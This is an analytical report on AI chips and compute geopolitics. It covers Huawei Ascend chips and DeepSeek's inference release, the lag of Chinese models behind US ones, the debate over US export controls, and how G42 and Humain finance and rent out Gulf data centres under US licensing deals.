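On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. The company said the system was already serving substantial traffic from real users. During a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had already stored most of the input from earlier requests, which makes a fast reply much easier.

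This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can serve a popular model, but not that they can train one, and training is where they have done worst. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software DeepSeek has just released also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has not committed to Huawei alone.

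Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

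DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). Together, the chips would have about the same computing power as Horinger has now. They would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other Chinese developers would have to wait for theirs.

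### How far behind Chinese models are

China's best models are much closer to the American frontier than its chips are. Most of them are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber security. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China's models as level with those of the G7 countries and their partners.

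The estimates differ partly because they cover different skills. Raschka used a broad set of benchmark scores, and a model can do well on those while lagging at something harder, such as breaking into computers. Comparisons with public American models also make the lag look shorter, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. A single new release can change any estimate by months.

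Chinese developers also have two sources of help besides domestic chips. They have trained models on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, so a short lag may show only that the controls had gaps. Some have also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Both are getting harder to use. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes a delay to GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to the new limits on renting chips abroad and to measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation.

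Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the upper end of the possible lag at nine months.

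These are forecasts, and a complete cut-off is harsher than the November 2026 rule, which still lets BIS license large rentals.

### What the Chinese government is doing

The Chinese government plans where data centres go. Under a national project called East Data, West Compute, companies build them in the interior, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded coast. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counted 633 large data centres in 2023, a year after the project began.

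Inner Mongolia's computing capacity has grown especially fast. It nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, about what one H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. If the official figure counts 16-bit operations, the region has about a third of the computing power of Colossus 2.

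China's industry ministry reportedly wants 9,800 exaflops of compute nationwide by 2030, with $532 billion of investment over five years (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). On the same assumption, that equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. To meet the target, China would have to increase production very steeply after 2028 or import a lot of chips.

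Goujon and colleagues rate China as ahead in energy and raw materials but behind in chips and cloud computing. Plentiful electricity lets China run less energy-efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

The government also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It has required technology companies to use more of them, and as of May 2026 it was reportedly considering its own restrictions on chip imports, according to Noah Tan. The government showed little enthusiasm when the Trump administration offered to allow sales of the H200. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when a licence is available.

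This puts the government at odds with its own AI developers, who still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. If officials made them use only Huawei's, their models would probably be worse in the short term, but Huawei would lose customers if developers could buy freely. The government seems to have compromised by pressing developers to buy domestic chips while tolerating their renting chips abroad.

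China's main leverage over the United States is rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking. China's export restrictions in 2025 led to the truce in which BIS suspended controls on subsidiaries of listed companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. So retaliation has already weakened the controls at least once. Tan regards the truce as a tactical pause, since China can restrict exports again at any time.

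### The case that the controls bought time

Supporters of the controls can point to clear effects on Chinese chips. SMIC can't make denser chips because it can't buy the best chipmaking machines. Huawei can't get enough memory because US rules restrict foreign sales of it. Both limits have affected Huawei's designs. It made the processors in the Ascend 950 smaller than those in the 910C, probably because smaller ones are easier to make without defects, and it gave half of its 2026 chips slower memory.

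Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that compute is likely to decide the contest in AI, and that China's chips are falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. The benefit of the controls looks greatest to people who expect AI to take over much of the work of designing its successors. If that happens within a few years, the country with the most compute could get far ahead, and even a temporary lead would be very valuable.

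The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if looser rules let China get 3 million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This is about as close as anyone has come to the missing comparison. It is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, by which 3 million H200s have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

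The case for the controls is weakest on AI models, where a delay matters most. If Chinese developers are three months behind with a tenth of the world's new compute, the controls have not yet slowed them much. Supporters can reply that smuggling, rented compute and distillation hid the effect, and that it will appear now that the United States is closing those routes. That may be right, but supporters who argue this can't also call the past four years a success.

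### The case that the controls hastened self-sufficiency

Huawei used to have trouble persuading Chinese developers to use its chips, because Nvidia's were better and had software that worked. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no better choice. Those customers pay for the next generation of chips, find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. DeepSeek's release, for example, lets other companies use the work it did to make Huawei's Ascend chips run well.

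Jensen Huang and others who want more sales to China argue that tighter controls only speed up China's development of its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls gained time, but argues that they also produced a separate Chinese industry free of Western influence. Once that industry is good enough, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to threaten to stop them.

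Huawei already has more buyers than chips to sell, which weakens this argument. More demand can't supply the memory that Chinese factories don't yet know how to make in quantity. The Chinese government also wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and discourages purchases of Nvidia chips even when the United States allows them, so it might have protected Huawei's home market even without the controls.

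Export controls on chipmaking machines and memory hold back Huawei's factories, while controls on finished AI chips push customers to Huawei. Both sides of the debate tend to treat these controls as one policy, but the United States could keep those on machines and memory and relax those on finished chips. Its policy on the H200 has moved in that direction since January 2026. The drawback, which CFR describes, is that the chips that take customers from Huawei also go to Chinese AI developers.

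Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates, for two US policies, how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies would rent from large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its limits on rentals, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

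| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead in 2030. But if production grows fast only because of strict controls, the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under both policies, and strict controls give it a larger lead only for a few years before then. Whether that temporary gain justifies strict controls depends on how much AI can do by 2030.

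### What would settle the argument

Huawei's production in 2027 will be the most useful evidence, because the company should have used up its stockpile of foreign memory by then. If its output falls well below 880,000 H100-equivalents, the growth of the past two years came largely from that stockpile. If output keeps doubling without smuggled memory, Chinese factories are catching up faster than Epoch AI expects, and the case for self-sufficiency will be much stronger.

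A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would also be strong evidence, provided the developer disclosed how many chips it used and for how long. If the training run took three times as many chip-hours as it would have on H100s, that would show that the controls still put Chinese developers at a large disadvantage.

The lag of Chinese models will be harder to interpret. Any effect of the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals should appear later that year, but American companies are blocking distillation at the same time. Researchers could compare developers that relied on foreign rentals with those that mostly used chips in China. If only the first group slows, compute is the more likely cause.

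Sales of Nvidia's H200 would test the claim that the controls help Huawei by sending it customers, provided the Chinese government allows the purchases. If Chinese companies buy large numbers of H200s and cancel orders for Huawei's Ascend chips, the controls were helping Huawei. If they buy H200s and still take every Ascend that Huawei can make, Huawei's sales are limited by supply, and selling Nvidia chips to China mainly gives it more compute.

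## How Gulf states sell computing capacity

With American approval, the Gulf states can buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips, which Chinese AI companies have plenty of work for but can't easily buy. The Gulf states still have to find enough customers, however. Two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, are planning data centres so large that their home markets would struggle to fill them, and they hope to sell much of the capacity abroad.

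### From oil money to a tenant's rent

The business starts with state money. According to the Middle East Institute, four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds are in the Gulf. The government also provides land and arranges the power supply. A state-backed company then puts up the buildings, imports chips from Nvidia or another American designer, and looks for tenants.

Some customers rent only space with power and cooling, and install their own chips. Others also rent the chips. A third group pays for a finished AI service, such as a chatbot, and may not know or care which chips it runs on.

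| What the tenant buys | What the broker provides | What the broker controls | The broker's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in a building | Land, power, cooling | Who moves in, and whether the power stays on | The building stands empty |
| Use of chips | The same, plus chips | Who uses the chips, and for how long | Newer chips make the old ones hard to rent out |
| A finished AI service | The same, plus a model | What users can do with the model | Users prefer another model |

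A broker would normally want a higher margin for each additional risk it takes on, though there seem to be no public figures on whether G42 or Humain gets one. Buying chips adds the most to the money at risk. At Humain's planned ratio of power to chips, a megawatt powers about 320 chips, which cost nearly $13 million at $40,000 each. The chips may be out of date in five years, while a power line lasts for decades.

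Long contracts make it easier to borrow that money. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's note on financing compute, explains that lenders can rely on a project's own income if customers sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Without such contracts, the lender usually wants a rich parent company behind the loan, and both Gulf companies have one.

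### G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose subsidiary Khazna builds the data centres. In May 2025, G42 and its American partners announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. It was to use Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to the official launch statement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

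It is unclear whether G42 is renting out only the buildings or the chips inside them as well. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips too, and puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. If that is right, G42 has taken on most of the financial risk of a site whose main user, OpenAI, had not signed a lease by September 2026.

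Khazna has built quickly. Crews began clearing the land in June 2025, and on 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. It is now testing the power, cooling and equipment before customers move in, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A year earlier, Kamel (2025) had reported a slightly earlier target in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, so the delay is small. In *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the UAE Embassy promised 500 megawatts in 2026, which now looks unachievable.

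Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Epoch AI notes that the centre is more than a year late.

Khazna needs eight more buildings of the same size to complete Stargate UAE. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported in October that G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt within three years. Epoch AI's median estimate for completion is January 2028. The completed cluster would cost $37.9 billion and have about 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as Amazon's New Carlisle site.

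The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported in October 2025 that talks with large American cloud companies about this capacity were continuing. Officials have been revising the plan since the Iranian strikes of March 2026 and will probably spread the remaining capacity over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work on the campus is going ahead as planned. Power could also become a constraint. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now.

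### Humain and its lenders

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which has about $900 billion, set up Humain in May 2025. On 1 November 2026 the oil company Aramco bought 49% of Humain. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing equipment and other digital assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

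In September, Humain planned to reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). By November it was aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Part of the difference may come from what Humain counts, because the September figure was for computing capacity and the November one is for data centres, which also need power for cooling.

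At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt for Stargate UAE, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, an eighth of everything PIF owns. Aramco's $2.6 billion would pay for less than 70 megawatts. Humain therefore can't get near its target unless tenants, partners or lenders pay for most of the chips, which gives it a good reason to act as a landlord where it can.

Humain got its first large loans from the National Infrastructure Fund, a government lender, which agreed on 8 November 2026 to lend it up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. At Humain's usual ratio, 25 megawatts is about 8,000 chips, so the $293 million comes to about $36,000 per chip, which would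 pay for the chips and little else.

Nexithon Technologies sees the larger loan as a bet that grid connections will soon be scarcer than chips. This seems sensible because the connection takes years to build and costs a small fraction of what the chips for a gigawatt would, while Humain can buy chips later for the tenants it finds. But if the tenants don't come, the state will have paid for substations that nobody needs yet. Humain and the fund have not disclosed how much of the money Humain has drawn.

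The fund's published rules require a project to have customers for at least half of its capacity when the loan is finalised. But customers in "advanced negotiation" count, so a project could meet this requirement without any signed contracts.

PIF has told its companies to rely less on state money. Humain plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and is looking for investors for a $2.5 billion data centre fund. An adviser told Hancock that if Humain lists in 2029, the public would be investing before the company had met most of its building costs. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, which would raise money and might also protect its supply of chips.

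Qatar is at an earlier stage. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that Qatar's national AI company, Qai, is the local partner in Brookfield's $20 billion project, and that the government has set up a separate $2.5 billion fund. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the project would build about half a gigawatt.

### What exists so far

Announcements about the Gulf often mix capacity that is running with capacity that somebody hopes to build. The table separates them.

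| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 GW campus (announced May 2025), including 1 GW by about January 2028 | 3 GW by 2030 (Humain's target, November 2026) |
| Licensed | Tens of thousands of Nvidia chips (November 2025); no licence needed from July 2026 until 2027 | Tens of thousands of Nvidia chips (November 2025) |
| Built or under construction | 200 MW in commissioning and 100 MW close to handover (December 2026) | 100 MW under construction at Neom (November 2026) |
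| Operating | None at Stargate UAE (18 November 2026) | 467 MW at data centres of all kinds (first quarter of 2026) |

Fortune (2025) reports the 2025 approvals, and Hancock describes the later exemption for G42. The Saudi operating figure is the easiest to misread because it covers all of the country's data centres. Before 2025, Saudi companies built these mostly for ordinary cloud services, businesses and government agencies.

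The Gulf could take 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, according to the Middle East Institute. S&P Global reports that Humain alone aims for about 6% of the world's AI workload. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi and Humain's next 27,000 Nvidia chips would together have just over 1% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026. The forecasts aren't impossible, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have to build several times faster than they do now just to keep up with a growing market.

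### How much cheap electricity saves

In a pitch to the AI industry, Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, said that "data centres need lower-cost energy", Middle East Eye reports. Cloud companies in Saudi Arabia pay $0.048 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, compared with an average of about $0.09 for American industry, according to *The Landlord Question*, an analysis by Marks for the Gulf-focused think tank AGSI. It also cites an estimate from KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre, that building and running a data centre costs 30% less in total in Saudi Arabia.

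Humain's own plans allow a check. In October 2026 it announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. A year has 8,760 hours, so a chip running at full load all year would save:

3.1 kW × 8,760 hours × ($0.09 − $0.048) = about $1,100

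The chip itself costs about $40,000, far more than that. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE imply about $70,000 per chip, including servers, networks and buildings. The table spreads both amounts over five years and leaves out interest.

| Yearly cost per chip | Chip only | Chip, servers, network and building |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Electricity at the American price | $2,450 | $2,450 |
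| Electricity at the Saudi price | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Saving from Saudi electricity | 11% | 7% |
| Saving if electricity were free | 23% | 15% |

For anyone who has to pay for chips, cheap power cannot explain a 30% saving, and even free power would not be enough. The saving would still be below 30% if American power prices were higher. Arab News' *Big tech bets on Saudi deserts for digital infrastructure* gives a range of $0.09 to $0.15 for the United States, and at the top of that range the saving would be 15–23%.

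The 30% figure makes sense for a landlord. Humain has a contract worth more than $2.3 billion for a 250-megawatt data centre, or about $9.4 million per megawatt. If this covers the building and its power and cooling systems, and the landlord spreads it over 20 years, it comes to $470,000 per megawatt a year. Electricity for each megawatt costs another $790,000 a year at the American price or $420,000 at the Saudi one. Assuming that an American building costs the same, the Saudi site is 29% cheaper in total. The tenant's saving is only around a tenth, because it must also buy chips at the world price.

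Heat reduces the advantage a little. The National Infrastructure Fund asks projects to aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better, meaning that the whole site draws at most 1.4 times the power of its computers. If an American site managed 1.2, the saving per chip would still be about $1,100. Cheaper electricity saves more when the bill is larger, but the Saudi site's extra cooling would offset that gain.

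In *AI and Energy*, a KAPSARC discussion paper, Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) find that utilisation and efficient hardware affect a Saudi project's costs more than the electricity tariff does. A chip with capital costs of $14,000 a year costs $2.00 per hour of useful work if it is busy 80% of the time and $2.13 if it is busy 75% of the time. A fall of five percentage points in utilisation therefore cancels the saving from cheap Saudi power, which is about 13 cents an hour.

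Speed also matters more than the price of electricity. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a one-year delay costs $500 million. Saudi electricity would save a 100-megawatt facility about $37 million a year, so it would take almost 14 years to make up for that delay. The 18 months that Khazna needed in Abu Dhabi are therefore a better selling point for the Gulf than its electricity prices.

### Who will rent the capacity

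Many of Humain's partners are selling to it. AMD has a $10 billion deal for 500 megawatts of its chips over five years. Qualcomm was to provide 200 megawatts of inference equipment in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing*. These deals reduce Humain's dependence on Nvidia, but they don't bring in rental income.

Saudi Arabia's Humain has fewer customers. In October 2026, Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI chips, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Neom, a planned city on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site will open in phases from late 2027 and should eventually reach 360 megawatts. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity that Humain is adding, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's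 Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Together, Nebius and the American customer would take about 3% of Humain's target for 2030. Elon Musk's xAI could take much more under a framework agreement for a data centre of at least 500 megawatts, although that agreement is not a lease.

Nebius is also a slightly odd anchor tenant because it is itself a broker and has to find customers for whatever it rents from Humain. Its agreement shows that another company in the business expects demand, but is weaker evidence of how many people want to run AI in Neom.

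Humain can create some demand at home. Aramco plans to use Humain's data centres, and Humain needs computing power for ALLaM, its own Arabic language model. Humain also plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or hire staff in the country. But when a start-up pays for computing capacity with Humain's investment, the revenue is weak evidence of what an independent customer would pay, and outside investors in the 2029 listing will want to know how much of Humain's income comes from companies it has funded.

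G42 has an obvious first tenant in OpenAI, and a government that wants to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. It is also the more ambitious of the two about finished services. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export them and has suggested that the planned infrastructure could reach about 4 billion people, a figure that describes how far the cables extend. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) points out that G42 did not name any overseas customers or forecast export revenue in its announcement.

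Chinese developers would be the most natural customers, as Marks observes, because they are short of chips and would welcome lower prices. Humain's promise not to build on Chinese technology would not stop it from renting American chips to Chinese companies. But the US requires a license for such rentals once they reach about 330 B200s, which is only about 1 megawatt at Humain's ratio of chips to power.

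### Why inference comes before training

Gulf companies have signed many more contracts for inference than for training. Marks gives two reasons. American developers have already committed to buying most of their training compute through 2027 from other suppliers. They would also face unsettled legal questions in Saudi Arabia, such as which country's law governs the weights of a model trained there and whether Riyadh could block an American demand for information about it. Saudi data law covers personal data and was not written with model weights in mind.

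Running a model in Riyadh requires putting a copy of its weights there, just as training does, so the legal reason explains less than it seems to. But inference is easier to move. A developer can send only an older or smaller model to serve customers in the region, and switch providers in a few weeks if the law or the politics changes. A company halfway through a training run has much more to lose from such a change.

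That flexibility helps the tenant but weakens the landlord's position. Marks argues that data-centre tenants can't switch suppliers as easily as oil buyers can, because their data, models and customers depend on the site. That is true of a bank that keeps its records there, but Marks also calls inference "migratory and price sensitive" and expects Gulf sites to compete for it with data centres in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Training would tie customers down for longer, but Gulf states have found it harder to attract.

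He also compares the Saudi plan to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, because a large national supply of compute might help the kingdom shape prices. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because OPEC's members own a large share of the world's oil, while Saudi Arabia has a small share of the world's compute and has to buy every chip from abroad.

A country that rents out computing capacity can try to develop its own technology too. Marks contrasts Singapore, which spent 30 years building universities and chip design companies around its semiconductor industry, with Ireland, which has hosted American cloud companies for decades without developing much technology of its own. Saudi Arabia has enough money to follow Singapore, but so far it has spent far more on infrastructure than on research, and Marks thinks it is following Ireland for now. The UAE has spread its investments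 more widely across the industry, so it depends less on income from renting out capacity.

### Who pays for the cheap power

The Saudi tariff is a political decision. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021), the cabinet approved a reduced rate for cloud companies in March 2021. Data centres used very little electricity at the time. In 2024 they used 2.8 terawatt-hours, or 0.85% of the national total. Alshehri and colleagues estimate that this could rise to 10.2–42.2 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 2.8–11.6% of the total.

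If supplying the power cost one cent per kilowatt-hour more than the tariff brings in, the state would have lost $28 million in 2024, and it would lose $422 million a year when supplying 42.2 terawatt-hours annually. If new supply cost as much as American industry pays, the loss would be about $1.8 billion a year, much of it for the benefit of foreign tenants. Marks warns that the government might then pass the cost on to utilities, other industries or households.

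The gap may be small. EnterpriseAM reports that the Al Shuaiba solar field produces power for just over one cent per kilowatt-hour, well below the tariff. But data centres also run at night, when they need power from gas, batteries or some other source, and the new power lines add to the cost.

The subsidy is also highest in the scenario where the business succeeds. Data centres would use 11.6% of the country's electricity only if the country had about 4.1 gigawatts of them and kept them busy. In the low-growth scenario, which Alshehri and colleagues call a credible basis for planning, the country has about 1 gigawatt in 2030, a third of what Humain alone is aiming for. The subsidy would then be modest, and the bigger loss would be idle buildings and grid connections. The researchers recommend building in stages as customers appear.

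If demand does arrive, the government can raise the tariff instead of paying the subsidy. At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, the annual saving on each of Humain's chips would fall from about $1,100 to about $800. Tenants that had already installed their chips would probably stay, but new tenants would have less reason to come.

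## Who holds the power in deals between Washington and the Gulf

Saudi Arabia sets its own electricity tariff, but the Saudi AI company Humain can't import advanced Nvidia chips without a US export licence. G42 in the UAE has not needed one since July 2026, but its exemption expires in April 2027. The US government has used its control over chips to obtain investment in the United States, distance from Chinese technology, security conditions, and a role for American companies in running many of the data centres.

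The Gulf states have bargaining power too. They own the land, the buildings and the power supply, and they finance several of the American companies that want to use them. The UAE also helped the United States in its war with Iran.

### How G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers

G42 used to run Huawei equipment and own shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance. According to *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026), a critical history of the deals, the Biden administration's Commerce Department persuaded G42 in secret talks to remove the equipment and sell the shares. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

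Microsoft and G42 signed an unusual contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the US and UAE governments helped negotiate. Nobody has released the text, so Chavez (2025) pieces together its terms from public statements in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. G42 promised to follow US export law and turn away Chinese customers. A joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the UAE's courts.

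In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft runs inside a G42 data centre. The contract appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, so it does not govern the much larger campus that G42 announced a year later.

G42's break with China was also partial. The United States got Huawei out of G42's data centres, the step that matters most for protecting the chips. But Powers notes that G42's ByteDance shares went to Lunate, another company under Sheikh Tahnoun, and that the UAE kept working with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology.

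### The agreements of 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the launch of the 5-gigawatt campus, the U.S. and UAE governments promised stricter checks on customers and reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

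The announcement did not include the number of chips the UAE would get. Press reports that Chavez cites put it at up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American companies operating in the UAE. American companies would then control four-fifths of the new chips. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require records of how the chips were used, and let American officials inspect the sites.

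The Saudi deals left more control with the local partner, Humain. Amazon and Humain announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion, with Amazon running the cloud services. Under a separate agreement, Humain would buy 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia and operate them itself. As of October 2025, neither deal had a published security agreement like Microsoft's.

The United States granted the first large licences on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting the country. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If a GB300 is roughly equivalent to a B200, each company could buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents. At Humain's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts, a small fraction of the capacity either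 company plans to build.

The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute supports the sales but wants the department to publish the requirements so that companies know what kind of data centre to build. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements are rigorous.

Humain may soon need another licence. The 27,000 chips it announced in October 2026 are within its allowance, but adding the 18,000 it had already planned to buy would bring the total above the limit.

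### The UAE's exemption from licensing

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable treatment in US export law. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the change mainly widened access to licence exceptions, although press reports described chips and military goods as licence-free for the UAE.

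Despite the UAE's new status, only some buyers there can get chips without a licence. BIS took the country out of Country Group D:4. That alone would have ended the licence requirement for most buyers there, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted certain recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them as UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless BIS approves them. BIS's rules on particular uses and users also still apply to exempt recipients, so G42 would need a licence for chips if it planned to rent large numbers of them to a Chinese company.

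The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't explain what would make G42 a US company, but selling shares to American investors is an obvious step, and G42 was considering a sale in 2026, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). This condition is the clearest sign of American power in the relationship, because the UAE built up G42 as its national AI company, and the easiest way for G42 to keep buying chips freely may be to become a US company.

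In return, the UAE repeated a promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If "matching" means dollar for dollar, the $37.9 billion Stargate UAE cluster would commit the UAE to investing another $37.9 billion in the United States.

BIS also cited the UAE's support in the Iran war. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chip access as a reward for military help. The UAE had very little computing power to bargain with in July, so its military help and money probably mattered much more.

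The table shows what each side gave and how much of each exchange is public.

| Date | From the American side | From the Gulf side | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 2024 | Microsoft's investment, chips for a site it runs | Removal of Huawei equipment, checks on customers | An outline of the contract |
| May 2025 | Support for the Abu Dhabi campus | Investment in the US, checks on customers | A summary without chip numbers |
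| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting duties | The number of chips but not the duties |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for named recipients in the UAE | A renewed promise to invest | The full rule but not the investment terms |

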